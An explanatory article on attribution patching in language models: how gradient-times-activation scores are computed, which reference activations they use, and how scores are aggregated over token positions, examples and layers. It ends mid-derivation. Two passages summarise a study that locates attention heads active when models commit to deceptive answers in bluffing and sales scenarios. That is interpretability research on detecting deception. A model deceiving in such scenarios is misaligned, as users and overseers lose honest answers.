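# Aggregating gradient-times-activation attribution scores across layers and token positions

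## The score of one component at one token position

A gradient-times-activation score estimates how much one internal part of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. Researchers compute it by multiplying the part's activation (the numbers it produced on a given input) by the gradient of the output, which measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. Researchers now use it mostly on large language models, as a low-compute first search for the parts worth studying.

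### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The model outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model). A stack of layers then works on these vectors, 48 layers in the case of GPT-2 XL. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention block and once from its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Apart from some rescaling steps,

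$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l .$$

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives this additive structure as the reason one can split a model's prediction into contributions.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the residual stream. Only heads move information between positions. The MLP block works on each position separately. It computes thousands of neurons, each a single number, and for each neuron it adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream.

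Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of directions called sparse features. There are many more features than the activation has dimensions (usually 16 to 128 times as many, according to the survey), but only a few are active on any one token.

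The unit of analysis can be a head, a neuron, a sparse feature or a residual-stream vector. A node is one such component at one token position, so the same head at the tenth and eleventh tokens counts as two nodes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *AtP*, a study from Google DeepMind.

Finally, the researcher has to choose a metric, the single number whose value the scores are supposed to explain. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent model continues with "Mary", a natural metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) notes that such logit differences are common in circuit analyses. In *Attribution Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recommends them whenever the model faces a choice between two answers. Parts of the model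 that only establish that a name comes next raise both logits about equally, so their effects cancel in the difference. Nanda advises against using the raw probability because it depends exponentially on the logits, so a change that recovers half of the gap in log probability can barely affect it. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the correct token, which doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare with. A node can matter a lot for one metric and not at all for another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which metric was used.

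### Activation patching

The most direct way to learn what a node contributes is to change its activation and measure the effect on the metric. Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores all activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one node's activation with its stored value, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the node carried information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The researcher repeats this for every node of interest.

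The second prompt determines which parts of the model patching can locate. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that represent the language of the text. If the two prompts name the same landmark but the correct completion is its city in one and its country in the other, patching locates the parts that select which fact to retrieve.

The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying an activation from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it tests whether the node is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the node is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show how much the results can differ. If a component C works only when A and B are both intact, restoring A alone does not restore C, but damaging A alone breaks it. If C works when either A or B is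 intact, restoring A alone restores C, and damaging A alone has no effect.

In symbols, let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of the node's activation $a$, with the prompt held fixed, and let $a'$ be the replacement. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

Measuring every node this way takes a lot of compute, because each one needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), and all the passes must be repeated for each new prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, or about 2.6 million at each position, for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Running the model that many times to explain one prediction is impractical.

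### The first-order estimate

The gradient of the metric at a node is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. A slope of 3 means that raising that number by 0.01 raises the metric by about 0.03. Taylor's theorem turns these slopes into a prediction for larger changes. Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change that the patch makes. Then

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

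where the dot stands for the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot (a' - a).$$

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same expansion to describe the error. The largest dropped term normally grows with the square of the change, and the remaining error grows with its cube if the second derivatives vary smoothly over that change. The estimate is therefore exact if the metric responds linearly to the node, and good if the patch is small. It can be far off for a large patch, especially if the metric is flat at $a$ and steep further along (saturation).

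The simplest case is $a' = 0$. The activation then changes by $-a$, and the predicted change in the metric is $-\nabla M(a) \cdot a$. So the product of gradient and activation estimates how far the metric would fall if the node's output were set to zero.

The estimate takes little compute because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Backpropagation starts at the metric and works backwards through the layers, using the gradient at each layer to compute the gradient at the layer before. Training software uses these intermediate gradients to adjust the weights and then discards them, but here the researcher keeps them. The full method takes one forward pass on the original prompt to get every $a$, one forward pass on the second prompt to get every $a'$, and one backward pass on the original prompt to get every gradient. Each node's score then takes one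 subtraction and one dot product. Three passes are enough for all 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the Chinchilla example, and if the replacement is zero, the second forward pass is unnecessary.

Nanda compares activation patching with attribution patching for the attention heads in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 48 layers of 25 heads, so activation patching needs 120,000 forward passes, one for each head at each position. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, counting a backward pass as two, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then split by position only the heads that mattered.

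### What the activation is compared with

Suppose a node's activation consists of two numbers, (2, −1), and the gradient of the metric there is (3, 4). The plain score is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2, so zeroing the node should change the metric by −2. If the same node has the activation (1, 1) on a second prompt, moving from (2, −1) to (1, 1) changes the activation by (−1, 2), and the predicted change in the metric is 3 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = +5.

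The node and the gradient are the same in both calculations, yet the predictions have opposite signs, and both can be correct. The −2 estimates what would happen if the node contributed nothing. The +5 estimates what would happen if the node behaved as it does on the second prompt. This node props the metric up compared with silence and holds it down compared with the other prompt. (Signs in the literature need some care. Subtracting the reference from the activation, instead of the other way round, gives −5 for the second case.)

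The value that stands in for the node's own activation is the reference activation, and three choices are common.

A reference value of zero requires no second prompt, so it works on any text. It is also the least selective choice, because zeroing a node deletes everything the node carries. In the Colosseum sentence, that may include information about the landmark, the language and the kind of sentence. Nanda tried a zero-reference score for attention weights on the John and Mary task and found that it seemed to pick up heads involved in working out that a name should come next, which the comparison of two prompts had been designed to exclude. Zero is also an arbitrary value for a head or a residual-stream vector, and later layers may never have received such an input in training. It is a more natural reference for a sparse feature, because most features are at zero on most tokens.

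Using the average activation over a dataset as the reference removes only what is specific to the current prompt. A node that outputs the same vector on every text therefore scores zero, even if the model depends heavily on that vector. Heimersheim and Nanda call averaging slightly more principled than zeroing, but they generally prefer to take the reference from a second prompt.

Taking the reference activation from a second prompt gives the narrowest comparison. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the scores highlight nodes whose activations differ between Merkel and Biden. Nodes that establish that the answer should be a country have the same activation on both prompts, so $a' - a$ and the score are both zero. The scores are therefore useful for studying how the model tells the two politicians apart, but a low score doesn't prove that a node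 plays no part in the answer. The reference activation also tends to be realistic, since the model produced it on some text.

### Total and direct effects

A change at an early node can reach the output directly through the residual stream or by altering what later heads and MLPs compute. The total effect is the change in the metric when a node changes and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the part of that change that reaches the target without passing through other nodes.

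Suppose the metric is $2a + b$, where $b$ is a later node that computes $3a$. Lowering $a$ by 1 lowers the metric by 5: 2 directly and 3 through $b$. The gradient of the metric with respect to $a$ is also 5, because the chain rule adds up the slopes along all routes. An ordinary gradient therefore estimates the total effect. Freezing $b$, or treating it as a constant during the backward pass, reduces the gradient to 2, which estimates the direct effect. The same arithmetic can isolate the connection between two components, which gives an edge score.

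Standard activation patching also measures the total effect, so the gradient estimates the same quantity that patching measures. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, define a component's effect by shifting its activation and recomputing all later layers. Path patching instead lets the change reach only one chosen component.

The distinction between direct and total effects matters a great deal in a language model. The model computes its next-token prediction from the residual stream at the last position, and only attention heads can bring information there from earlier positions. Kramár and colleagues point out that a node at any earlier position therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero on the prediction, even if the whole answer depends on it. They add that direct effects are easy to compute exactly for every node. Total effects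 take far more computation, so they are the ones worth estimating.

### Where the method came from

The idea goes back at least to the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed a measure of the relevance of a network's units, for both trimming the network and understanding it. Reed and Marks (1999) explain the method in *Neural Smithing*. A unit's relevance is the error without the unit minus the error with it. To avoid deleting units one by one, Mozer and Smolensky multiply each unit's activity by a gate, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 if the unit is removed. They then take the derivative of the error with respect to the gate. By the chain rule, that derivative, at a gate value of 1, is the gradient at the unit times the unit's activity.

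*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) derived the product again, as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, to shrink image-recognition networks. Optimal Brain Damage, an influential earlier method, had ignored this term on the grounds that gradients tend to zero by the end of training. Molchanov and colleagues argued that the product averages about zero but still varies between examples, and that its typical size is informative, so they scored each part by the product's absolute value. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later used this score in interpretability to extract circuits from image networks.

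Meanwhile, researchers were multiplying gradients by inputs to explain single predictions. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The paper also points out that this method can miss information carried by an inactive ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero and has zero gradient for all negative inputs. The paper's own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with a "reference activation". Its scores are complete, meaning that they sum to the output's change from the reference.

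Nanda's contribution, from a project at Anthropic in February and March 2022, was to use a second prompt as the reference and treat the product as an approximation of activation patching at every node of a language model. Nanda tested it on GPT-2 Small with the John and Mary task. The estimates agreed well with real patching for the outputs of attention heads and for most whole layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for residual-stream vectors, as the theory predicts, because the approximation suits small changes and swapping an entire residual-stream vector is a large one. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, in which every node is scored and the highest-scoring ones are then tested with real activation patching. Testing a node with a wrongly high score takes only one extra forward pass, but a node with a wrongly low score may never be tested. Kramár and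 colleagues follow the same procedure, and by 2026 Zhang and Wang described attribution patching as a standard building block of automated circuit discovery.

### One number per component

The scores form a table with an entry for every layer, component and token position. For the heads of GPT-2 XL on 100 tokens, the table has 120,000 entries, and there is a new table for every prompt pair. People usually want to know which heads matter for a behaviour, or which layers contribute most to it, rather than the score of head 7 of layer 20 at the 63rd token, so they need one number per component or per layer. Molchanov and colleagues already averaged their products over the positions in an image and rescaled them layer by layer before ranking. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of how language models commit to a deceptive answer while reasoning, sums each head's scores over all the tokens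 of a sentence and ranks the heads by the result.

A single entry in the table predicts the outcome of one experiment on one node. Summing, averaging or ranking thousands of entries makes it much less clear which experiment, if any, the result predicts.

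## Adding scores over token positions and examples

The easiest combination to interpret is the signed sum, which adds a component's scores over all token positions and keeps their signs. Take one attention head on a prompt of $T$ tokens. Write $a_t$ for its output at position $t$, $a'_t$ for the replacement, and $s_t = \nabla_t M \cdot (a'_t - a_t)$ for its score there. If the researcher replaces the head's output at every position at once, the metric changes by

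$$M(a'_1, \dots, a'_T) - M(a_1, \dots, a_T) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t .$$

By Taylor's theorem, the first-order effect of changing $T$ activations together is the sum of their separate first-order effects. The signed sum of the scores therefore estimates the effect of activation patching on a set of nodes, which Kramár and colleagues define in the same way as for a single node. Adding the scores over only part of the prompt estimates the effect of patching that part.

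The copies of an attention head at different token positions don't take each other's outputs as input, so summing their scores doesn't count any effect twice. The sum does include the error in each score, plus a further error for each pair of positions whose effects depend on each other.

### Sums, maxima and means

In a hypothetical example, heads A and B process a four-token prompt, and heads C and D process a 60-token prompt. Head A scores 100, −95, 1 and 1 at the four positions, and head B scores 3 at every position. Head C scores 0.5 at every position, and head D scores 20 at one position and zero at the rest.

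| Combination | What it estimates | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | Effect of patching the head at all positions at once | 7 | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| Absolute sum | No single patch | 197 | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| Maximum (of absolute scores) | Size of the largest effect from patching one position | 100 | 3 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Mean (signed) | Average effect of patching one position | 1.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

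Going by the signed sum, patching B everywhere should move the metric by 12 and patching A everywhere should move it by 7. But patching A at the first position alone should move it by 100, and the −95 at the second position cancels almost all of that. The sum of 7 is the right prediction for patching A at every position, because the two effects would offset each other in the experiment too, but it is badly misleading for someone who wants to know where the model does something important.

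A's total is also more sensitive than B's to errors in the scores. If the true effect at A's first position is 110 instead of 100, the total should be 17 instead of 7. A 10% error in every one of B's scores changes B's total by at most 1.2.

The absolute sum avoids cancellation by adding magnitudes, and it puts A far ahead, at 197 against 12. Mathematically, it is the largest total obtainable by choosing each score's sign:

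$$\sum_t |s_t| = \max_{\epsilon_t = \pm 1} \sum_t \epsilon_t s_t .$$

The absolute sum is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated changes the researcher can get by choosing which positions to patch. For A, patching only the positions with positive scores gives +102, and patching only those with negative scores gives −95, a difference of 197. No single patch from the second prompt corresponds to this total, because turning A's −95 into +95 would require pushing the activation away from its value on the second prompt, to a point that belongs to neither prompt. It makes sense to compute both the signed and absolute sums, since the second takes almost no extra work and the ratio of the signed sum to the absolute sum shows how much the scores cancel. The ratio is 7/197, or about 4%, for A and 100% for B.

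The maximum corresponds to a possible experiment, patching the head at its strongest position, but it ignores the rest of the prompt. Head C has 60 scores of 0.5 and head D has a single score of 20, so C ranks higher under either sum (30 to 20) and D ranks higher under the maximum (20 to 0.5). The sum is more relevant to switching off a whole head, while the maximum is better for finding the token at which a head does something specific, such as copying a name.

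Dividing the signed sum by the number of positions gives the mean. On a single prompt, the mean and the signed sum rank heads the same way, since every head has the same number of positions. Comparisons across prompts also depend on their length. Suppose the researcher adds 60 irrelevant tokens to the prompt, and D scores zero on all of them. D's sum and maximum remain at 20, but its mean halves from 0.33 to 0.17, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. If C still scores 0.5 at each new token, its mean remains at 0.5 and its sum doubles to 60. So on longer prompts, taking the mean lowers the scores of heads that act at only a few tokens, while taking the sum raises the scores of heads that act a little everywhere.

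An absolute sum over a long prompt can also consist largely of noise. Suppose a head has no effect, but each of its scores contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the errors mostly cancel in the signed sum, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3. They cannot cancel in the absolute sum, which comes to about 8. The maximum is only about 0.03.

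### How much the choice changes a ranking

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. Automated methods usually add up the scores of each connection, or edge, over positions, rank the edges by their totals, and then keep each edge at every position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this causes two kinds of mistake. Cancellation hides edges that matter, as with head A. Overestimation favours edges with a small effect at many positions over edges with a large effect at one, as with C and D.

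They measured both cancellation and overestimation on GPT-2 small with the John and Mary task. To detect cancellation, they compared two rankings of all edges. The first used the sum of absolute scores over positions and examples. For the second, they summed the signed scores over positions within each example, then summed the absolute values of these totals over examples. To detect overestimation, they compared the first ranking with one based on the sum of the largest absolute score from each example. For each comparison, they calculated the share of top-ranked edges in one list that were missing from the other. As a control, they applied the same aggregation method to three different subsets of the data to see how much the lists differ by chance.

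| Edges kept | Absolute vs signed sum over positions | Control | Absolute sum vs maximum over positions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% differ | 3.9% | 17.5% differ | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% differ | 2.4% | 14.6% differ | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% differ | 2.3% | 12.4% differ | 2.2% |

The order of the edges also changed. In the top 1%, the rank correlation was 0.76 between the absolute and signed rankings and 0.77 between the absolute-sum and maximum rankings, compared with about 0.98 in the controls. All the differences from the controls were statistically significant.

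So the choice of aggregation changes about one in six of the top-ranked edges, four or five times as many as a change of data does. More than 80% of them stay in place, which is reassuring if the researcher only wants a rough shortlist. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is right. If a method has to keep or remove an edge at all positions together, the signed sum is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of removing that edge alone, even when positive and negative scores cancel. The better argument against the signed sum is that there is usually no reason to treat all positions together. A model may well use the same edge for different purposes at different tokens, and a circuit describes this better if it can include the edge at some tokens and not others.

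### Edges that connect two positions

Keeping positions separate requires a score for every edge, including those that carry information from one token to another. The usual edge score multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at another component's input, which works only if both are at the same position.

Attention heads create the edges between positions. To set its attention weights at position $t$, a head compares a vector called a query with vectors called keys, one for each position up to $t$. A function called the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The head then mixes a third set of vectors, the values, using these weights. A head at position $t$ therefore depends on an earlier position $t'$ through that position's key and value.

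In position-aware edge attribution patching, Haklay and colleagues treat each of these dependencies as an edge. They replace a single key, value or query by its counterpart from the second prompt, recompute the head's output at position $t$, and multiply the change by the gradient of the metric:

$$\text{score} = (z_t^{*} - z_t) \cdot \nabla_{z_t} M ,$$

where $z_t$ is the head's original output and $z_t^{*}$ the recomputed one. For a value, the change in output is proportional to the attention weight between the two positions, so a token that the head ignores gets a score near zero. For a key or a query, they recompute the softmax itself, and use the gradient only for everything after the head. The score therefore reflects how much the attention weights really change.

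On the John and Mary prompts, the graph averages about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and nearly 26 million in Llama-3-8B. To build a circuit, Haklay and colleagues start at the output of the last position and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node that has no path from the input.

Haklay and colleagues first tried this on a task in which all prompts have the same number of tokens. Each prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 41. In the second prompt, the starting year ends in 01, which makes almost any continuation valid. The metric is the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. They used 500 examples to find the circuits and another 500 to measure their faithfulness, which is how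 much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is patched. They report faithfulness both as the circuit's metric as a fraction of the full model's and as how often the circuit predicts the same next token as the full model.

The circuits that keep positions separate reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this gap comes from how edges are counted. A circuit that ignores positions has to include each chosen edge at every position, even if it matters at only one. That is a disadvantage if the aim is a small, precise description of what the model does, but it makes the size of the gap weak evidence of how many edges the signed sum ranked wrongly.

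### Prompts of different lengths

In the year task, the seventh token always plays the same role, so it makes sense to average its scores over all examples. In ordinary text, the seventh token could be a name in one prompt and a comma in the next. Haklay and colleagues solve this problem with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt in the dataset contains in the same order. For example, the span labelled "subject" would be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14". In another prompt it could be "Black Plague", and the schema treats its tokens as a single position.

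Haklay and colleagues first compute scores for the actual tokens. For each pair of spans, they then add up the signed scores of all edges that run from a token in one span to a token in the other, average over the examples, and build the circuit from the results. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, they convert each edge between spans back into all the token-level edges it stands for. The schema limits cancellation, because the choice of spans determines which scores are added together, but it doesn't eliminate it. Positive and negative scores inside a span can still offset each other, and so can scores from different examples.

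The order of the spans matters in the John and Mary task because the repeated name comes first in some prompts and second in others. A single schema for both orders would have to put the two names into one span, even though they play opposite roles. Haklay and colleagues instead split the task into two datasets, each with its own schema.

Writing schemas by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote them and applied them to the prompts. It drafted three schemas from five examples each and merged them into one, repeating the process until it could apply the merged schema to at least 80% of those examples. In one variant, Claude also received a list of the tokens that mattered most to the model under study, as measured by gradient times input on each token's vector. In the year task, Claude put all four digits of the starting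 year into one span when it didn't have the list. When it did, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, and the small circuits became more faithful.

The final experiments covered the year task on GPT-2 small, the John and Mary task on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and a test of gender bias on Llama-3-8B. In all of them, circuits with separate spans could be much smaller than circuits without positions and still predict the full model's next token. The automatically written schemas with the list of important tokens did about as well as the human-written ones. These results are much better evidence for keeping positions separate than the differences between rankings, because they come from altering the model.

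The bias test uses prompts that describe, for example, a doctor and a nurse. Haklay and colleagues selected cases in which the model wrongly matched "she" to the stereotypically female job. Unexpectedly, small circuits often gave the correct answer, and the model's biased answer returned only as the circuits grew. One explanation they offer is that some components support both answers. Faithfulness can therefore fall before it rises, and a circuit made of the highest-scoring edges may not behave like the full model until it also includes many lower-scoring ones.

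A cruder way to align two texts is to match their tokens by position. *The Point of No Return* does this in its search for attention heads involved in deception. The study takes a piece of a model's reasoning and compares two possible next sentences, one that commits the model to deceiving and one that does not. The honest sentence supplies the reference activations, and if it is too short, the study adds more honest text until the lengths match. The metric is the negative average log probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence, so a positive score means that the patch should make that sentence less likely. The study adds up each head's signed scores over the tokens of the deceptive sentence.

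The study then patches the selected heads over the same stretch of text used to aggregate their scores. It uses the whole sentence because the method for detecting the commitment identifies a sentence, not a specific token. Using a card game that rewards bluffing, the study selected the smallest set of top-ranked heads whose patching at least halved the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence on validation examples. Depending on the model, this took between 8 and 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total. Patching them lowered the probability by 45% to 75% on new examples from the card game, and by 31% to 77% in four other settings, such as selling a used car. Patching random sets of the same size usually lowered it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in one model.

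Matching tokens by number is still a weakness. The fifth token may be a verb in one sentence and a name in the other, so the difference between the two activations reflects wording and grammar as well as honesty. Inserting activations from a different sentence could also make the original sentence less likely for reasons unrelated to deception. In the study's check for this, patching in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences lowered the probability less in all four models, so the content of the honest sentence seems to matter.

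### Averaging over examples

A ranking based on one prompt may reflect the peculiarities of that prompt, so researchers average over many. They then face the choice between signed and absolute scores a second time. If $S_i$ is a component's score on the $i$-th of $N$ prompt pairs, they can take the absolute value outside or inside the average:

$$\left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_i S_i \right| \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{N} \sum_i |S_i| .$$

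Suppose a head raises the metric by 10 on half the pairs and lowers it by 10 on the other half. Averaging the scores before taking the absolute value gives 0, which correctly predicts that patching the head won't change the average metric over the dataset. Taking the absolute value of each score before averaging gives 10, which correctly predicts how much patching will change the metric on a typical pair.

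Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging when they define a node's true contribution, but before averaging when they estimate it from gradients, because positive and negative estimates might otherwise cancel and hide an important node. For the same scores, the average of the absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so their estimate tends to overstate the contribution as they define it. This is sensible for making a shortlist to check with exact patching, but less suitable for reporting how large an effect is. More data doesn't remove the bias. If a node has no effect and its estimates are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1, then over 400 pairs the signed average will usually be within 0.1 of zero, while the average absolute value remains close to 0.8.

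Some cancellation between examples comes only from how the researcher set up the prompts, and it has a better remedy than taking absolute values. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade text from 1 to 5. Its metric is the expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by the model's probabilities. Each example pairs a clean prompt with a corrupted one, and the researchers deliberately gave the clean prompt the higher rating in only half of the pairs. A component that carries the model's judgment therefore raises the rating in one half and lowers it in the other, so its average score is close to zero.

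Feldhus and colleagues multiply every score by

$$m = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{EV}_{\text{clean}} - \text{EV}_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

where EV is the expected rating and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A positive score now always means that the component moves the rating towards that of the clean prompt. Consider a component with scores of +0.4 and −0.4 on two pairs that point in opposite directions. After the correction both scores are +0.4, and they no longer cancel. Another component might raise the rating by 0.4 in both pairs, whatever the quality of the text. Its corrected scores are +0.4 and −0.4, which average to zero, as they should for a component that doesn't track the judgment. Absolute values would give both components the same score of 0.4.

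They used this correction with position-aware edge attribution patching on five models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and five grading tasks. They tested the circuits by restoring the highest-ranked edges in the corrupted run to their clean values. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating (median over prompt pairs). This is a tiny share of the graph, which has about 1.46 million candidate edges for one of the tasks on Gemma-3-12B. Random edges recovered almost nothing. In two of the other four combinations, both on Gemma-3-12B, the top 200 edges also recovered almost nothing. The last two were on Llama-3.1-8B, where recovery climbed slowly on one task and peaked at about 40% on the other. The results are good evidence that position-aware rankings work on models much larger than GPT-2 small, but they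 don't show how much the sign correction contributed.

When a model writes a long response, each response token has its own metric and therefore its own attribution scores, which the researcher also has to combine. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) sums each edge's scores over input positions, then averages the sums over response positions and over all responses.

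### Why averaging first gives a different answer

It can be tempting to save memory by storing only a component's average activation and its average gradient, and multiplying the two at the end. This gives a different result from multiplying first and averaging afterwards. For an activation $z$ and a slope $g$ that both vary between examples,

$$\mathbb{E}[z g] = \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \operatorname{cov}(z, g),$$

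where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and the covariance measures whether $z$ and $g$ tend to be high together. Multiplying the averages drops the covariance.

Sparse features are especially prone to this error because they are inactive most of the time. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the others, and the slope of the metric is 2 when the feature is active and zero otherwise. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.2, so their product is 0.2. The correct average score is 2, ten times as large. If the slope is instead −0.5 on the prompts where the feature is inactive, the product of the averages becomes −0.25, while the correct score is still 2. The slopes on those prompts should not affect the score, because the feature has no activation there to remove, but they reverse its sign. The same error occurs within a single prompt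 if the researcher averages activations and gradients over tokens before multiplying.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive this split for the experiment of setting a feature to zero at every position of a prompt. The average first-order effect is

$$-\sum_t \mathbb{E}[z_t]\,\mathbb{E}[g_t] \;-\; \sum_t \operatorname{cov}(z_t, g_t),$$

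where $z_t$ is the feature's activation at position $t$ and $g_t$ is the slope of the output in the feature's direction. The covariance can have either sign. It disappears if the researcher adds the same fixed vector on every prompt, as in steering (pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour), because then only the slope varies. Guo and colleagues take these averages within groups of prompts that share the same task, answer and number of tokens. This avoids mixing prompts of different lengths, but it also leaves them with groups of no more than eleven prompts in the evaluation data.

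The tests covered features from one layer each of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or doing simple arithmetic. For a substantial share of the selected features, the covariance was larger in magnitude than the product of the averages. The product of averages is therefore a poor approximation for sparse features, and computing the product separately on each prompt is worth the extra storage.

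Guo and colleagues also compared the signed sum over positions with the measured effects of removing features. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked one feature first for this task, but setting it to zero at every position after the first made almost no difference. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient scores closely predicted both results. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so the aggregate figures are more informative. Among features whose removal had some effect, the sign of the gradient prediction was correct in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

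For comparison, they predicted the effects with a linear probe, a regression of the model's output on the feature's activation at the last token. The probe got the sign right in only 17% to 35% of cases. The comparison slightly disadvantages the probe, because they counted zero predictions as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that is never active at the last token. But such features were common. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the selected features even though their gradient scores were not negligible. Nearly all of these features were active only at earlier tokens.

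## What the scores within one layer add up to

Adding one component's scores over positions estimates the effect of patching that component at every position. A researcher can also add up the scores of everything in a layer, at every position. This total need not equal the metric. If it did, each score would be a share of the metric, so with a logit difference of 5, a node scoring 1 would account for a fifth of the difference.

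Scores with this property are called complete. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) calls the property conservation. If the reference is not zero, the scores should sum to the metric's change from the reference, as they do in DeepLIFT.

The requirement only makes sense for a set of activations that carries everything the rest of the network receives. In a transformer, the residual-stream vectors at one depth form such a set if every position is included. The attention heads of one layer don't, because the residual stream also carries information past them.

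### Euler's theorem

Whether the plain scores (those with a reference of zero) are complete depends on how the metric responds when the whole layer grows or shrinks. Let $h$ be all the activations in the layer, and suppose that multiplying them by any positive number $c$ multiplies the metric by $c^k$:

$$M(ch) = c^k M(h).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and then setting $c = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

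$$\sum_i h_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_i} = k\,M(h).$$

The left side is the sum of the plain scores. If doubling the layer's activations doubles the metric, $k$ is 1 and the scores are complete. If doubling them quadruples the metric, $k$ is 2 and the scores sum to twice the metric. If doubling them leaves the metric unchanged, $k$ is 0 and the scores sum to zero, however large the metric is.

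*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that ReLU networks without bias terms have $k = 1$. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, one hidden ReLU unit computes their sum, another computes the first minus the second, and the output is 2 times the first unit plus 5 times the second. The hidden activations are 3 and 0, so the output is 6 and the hidden scores are 6 and 0. The gradient at each input is 2, so the input scores are 2 and 4. The scores in each layer sum to 6, as they would with any number of layers. Most networks have biases, which are constants that contribute to the output without belonging to any activation. Hesse and colleagues removed them from image networks and found surprisingly little loss of accuracy.

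### Where transformers break completeness

Language models rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size before they use it. The simplest version divides the vector by its length. Take the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the metric be the first coordinate after the division, which is 0.6. The gradient is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{9}{125},\; -\tfrac{12}{125}\right) = \left(\tfrac{16}{125},\; -\tfrac{12}{125}\right),$$

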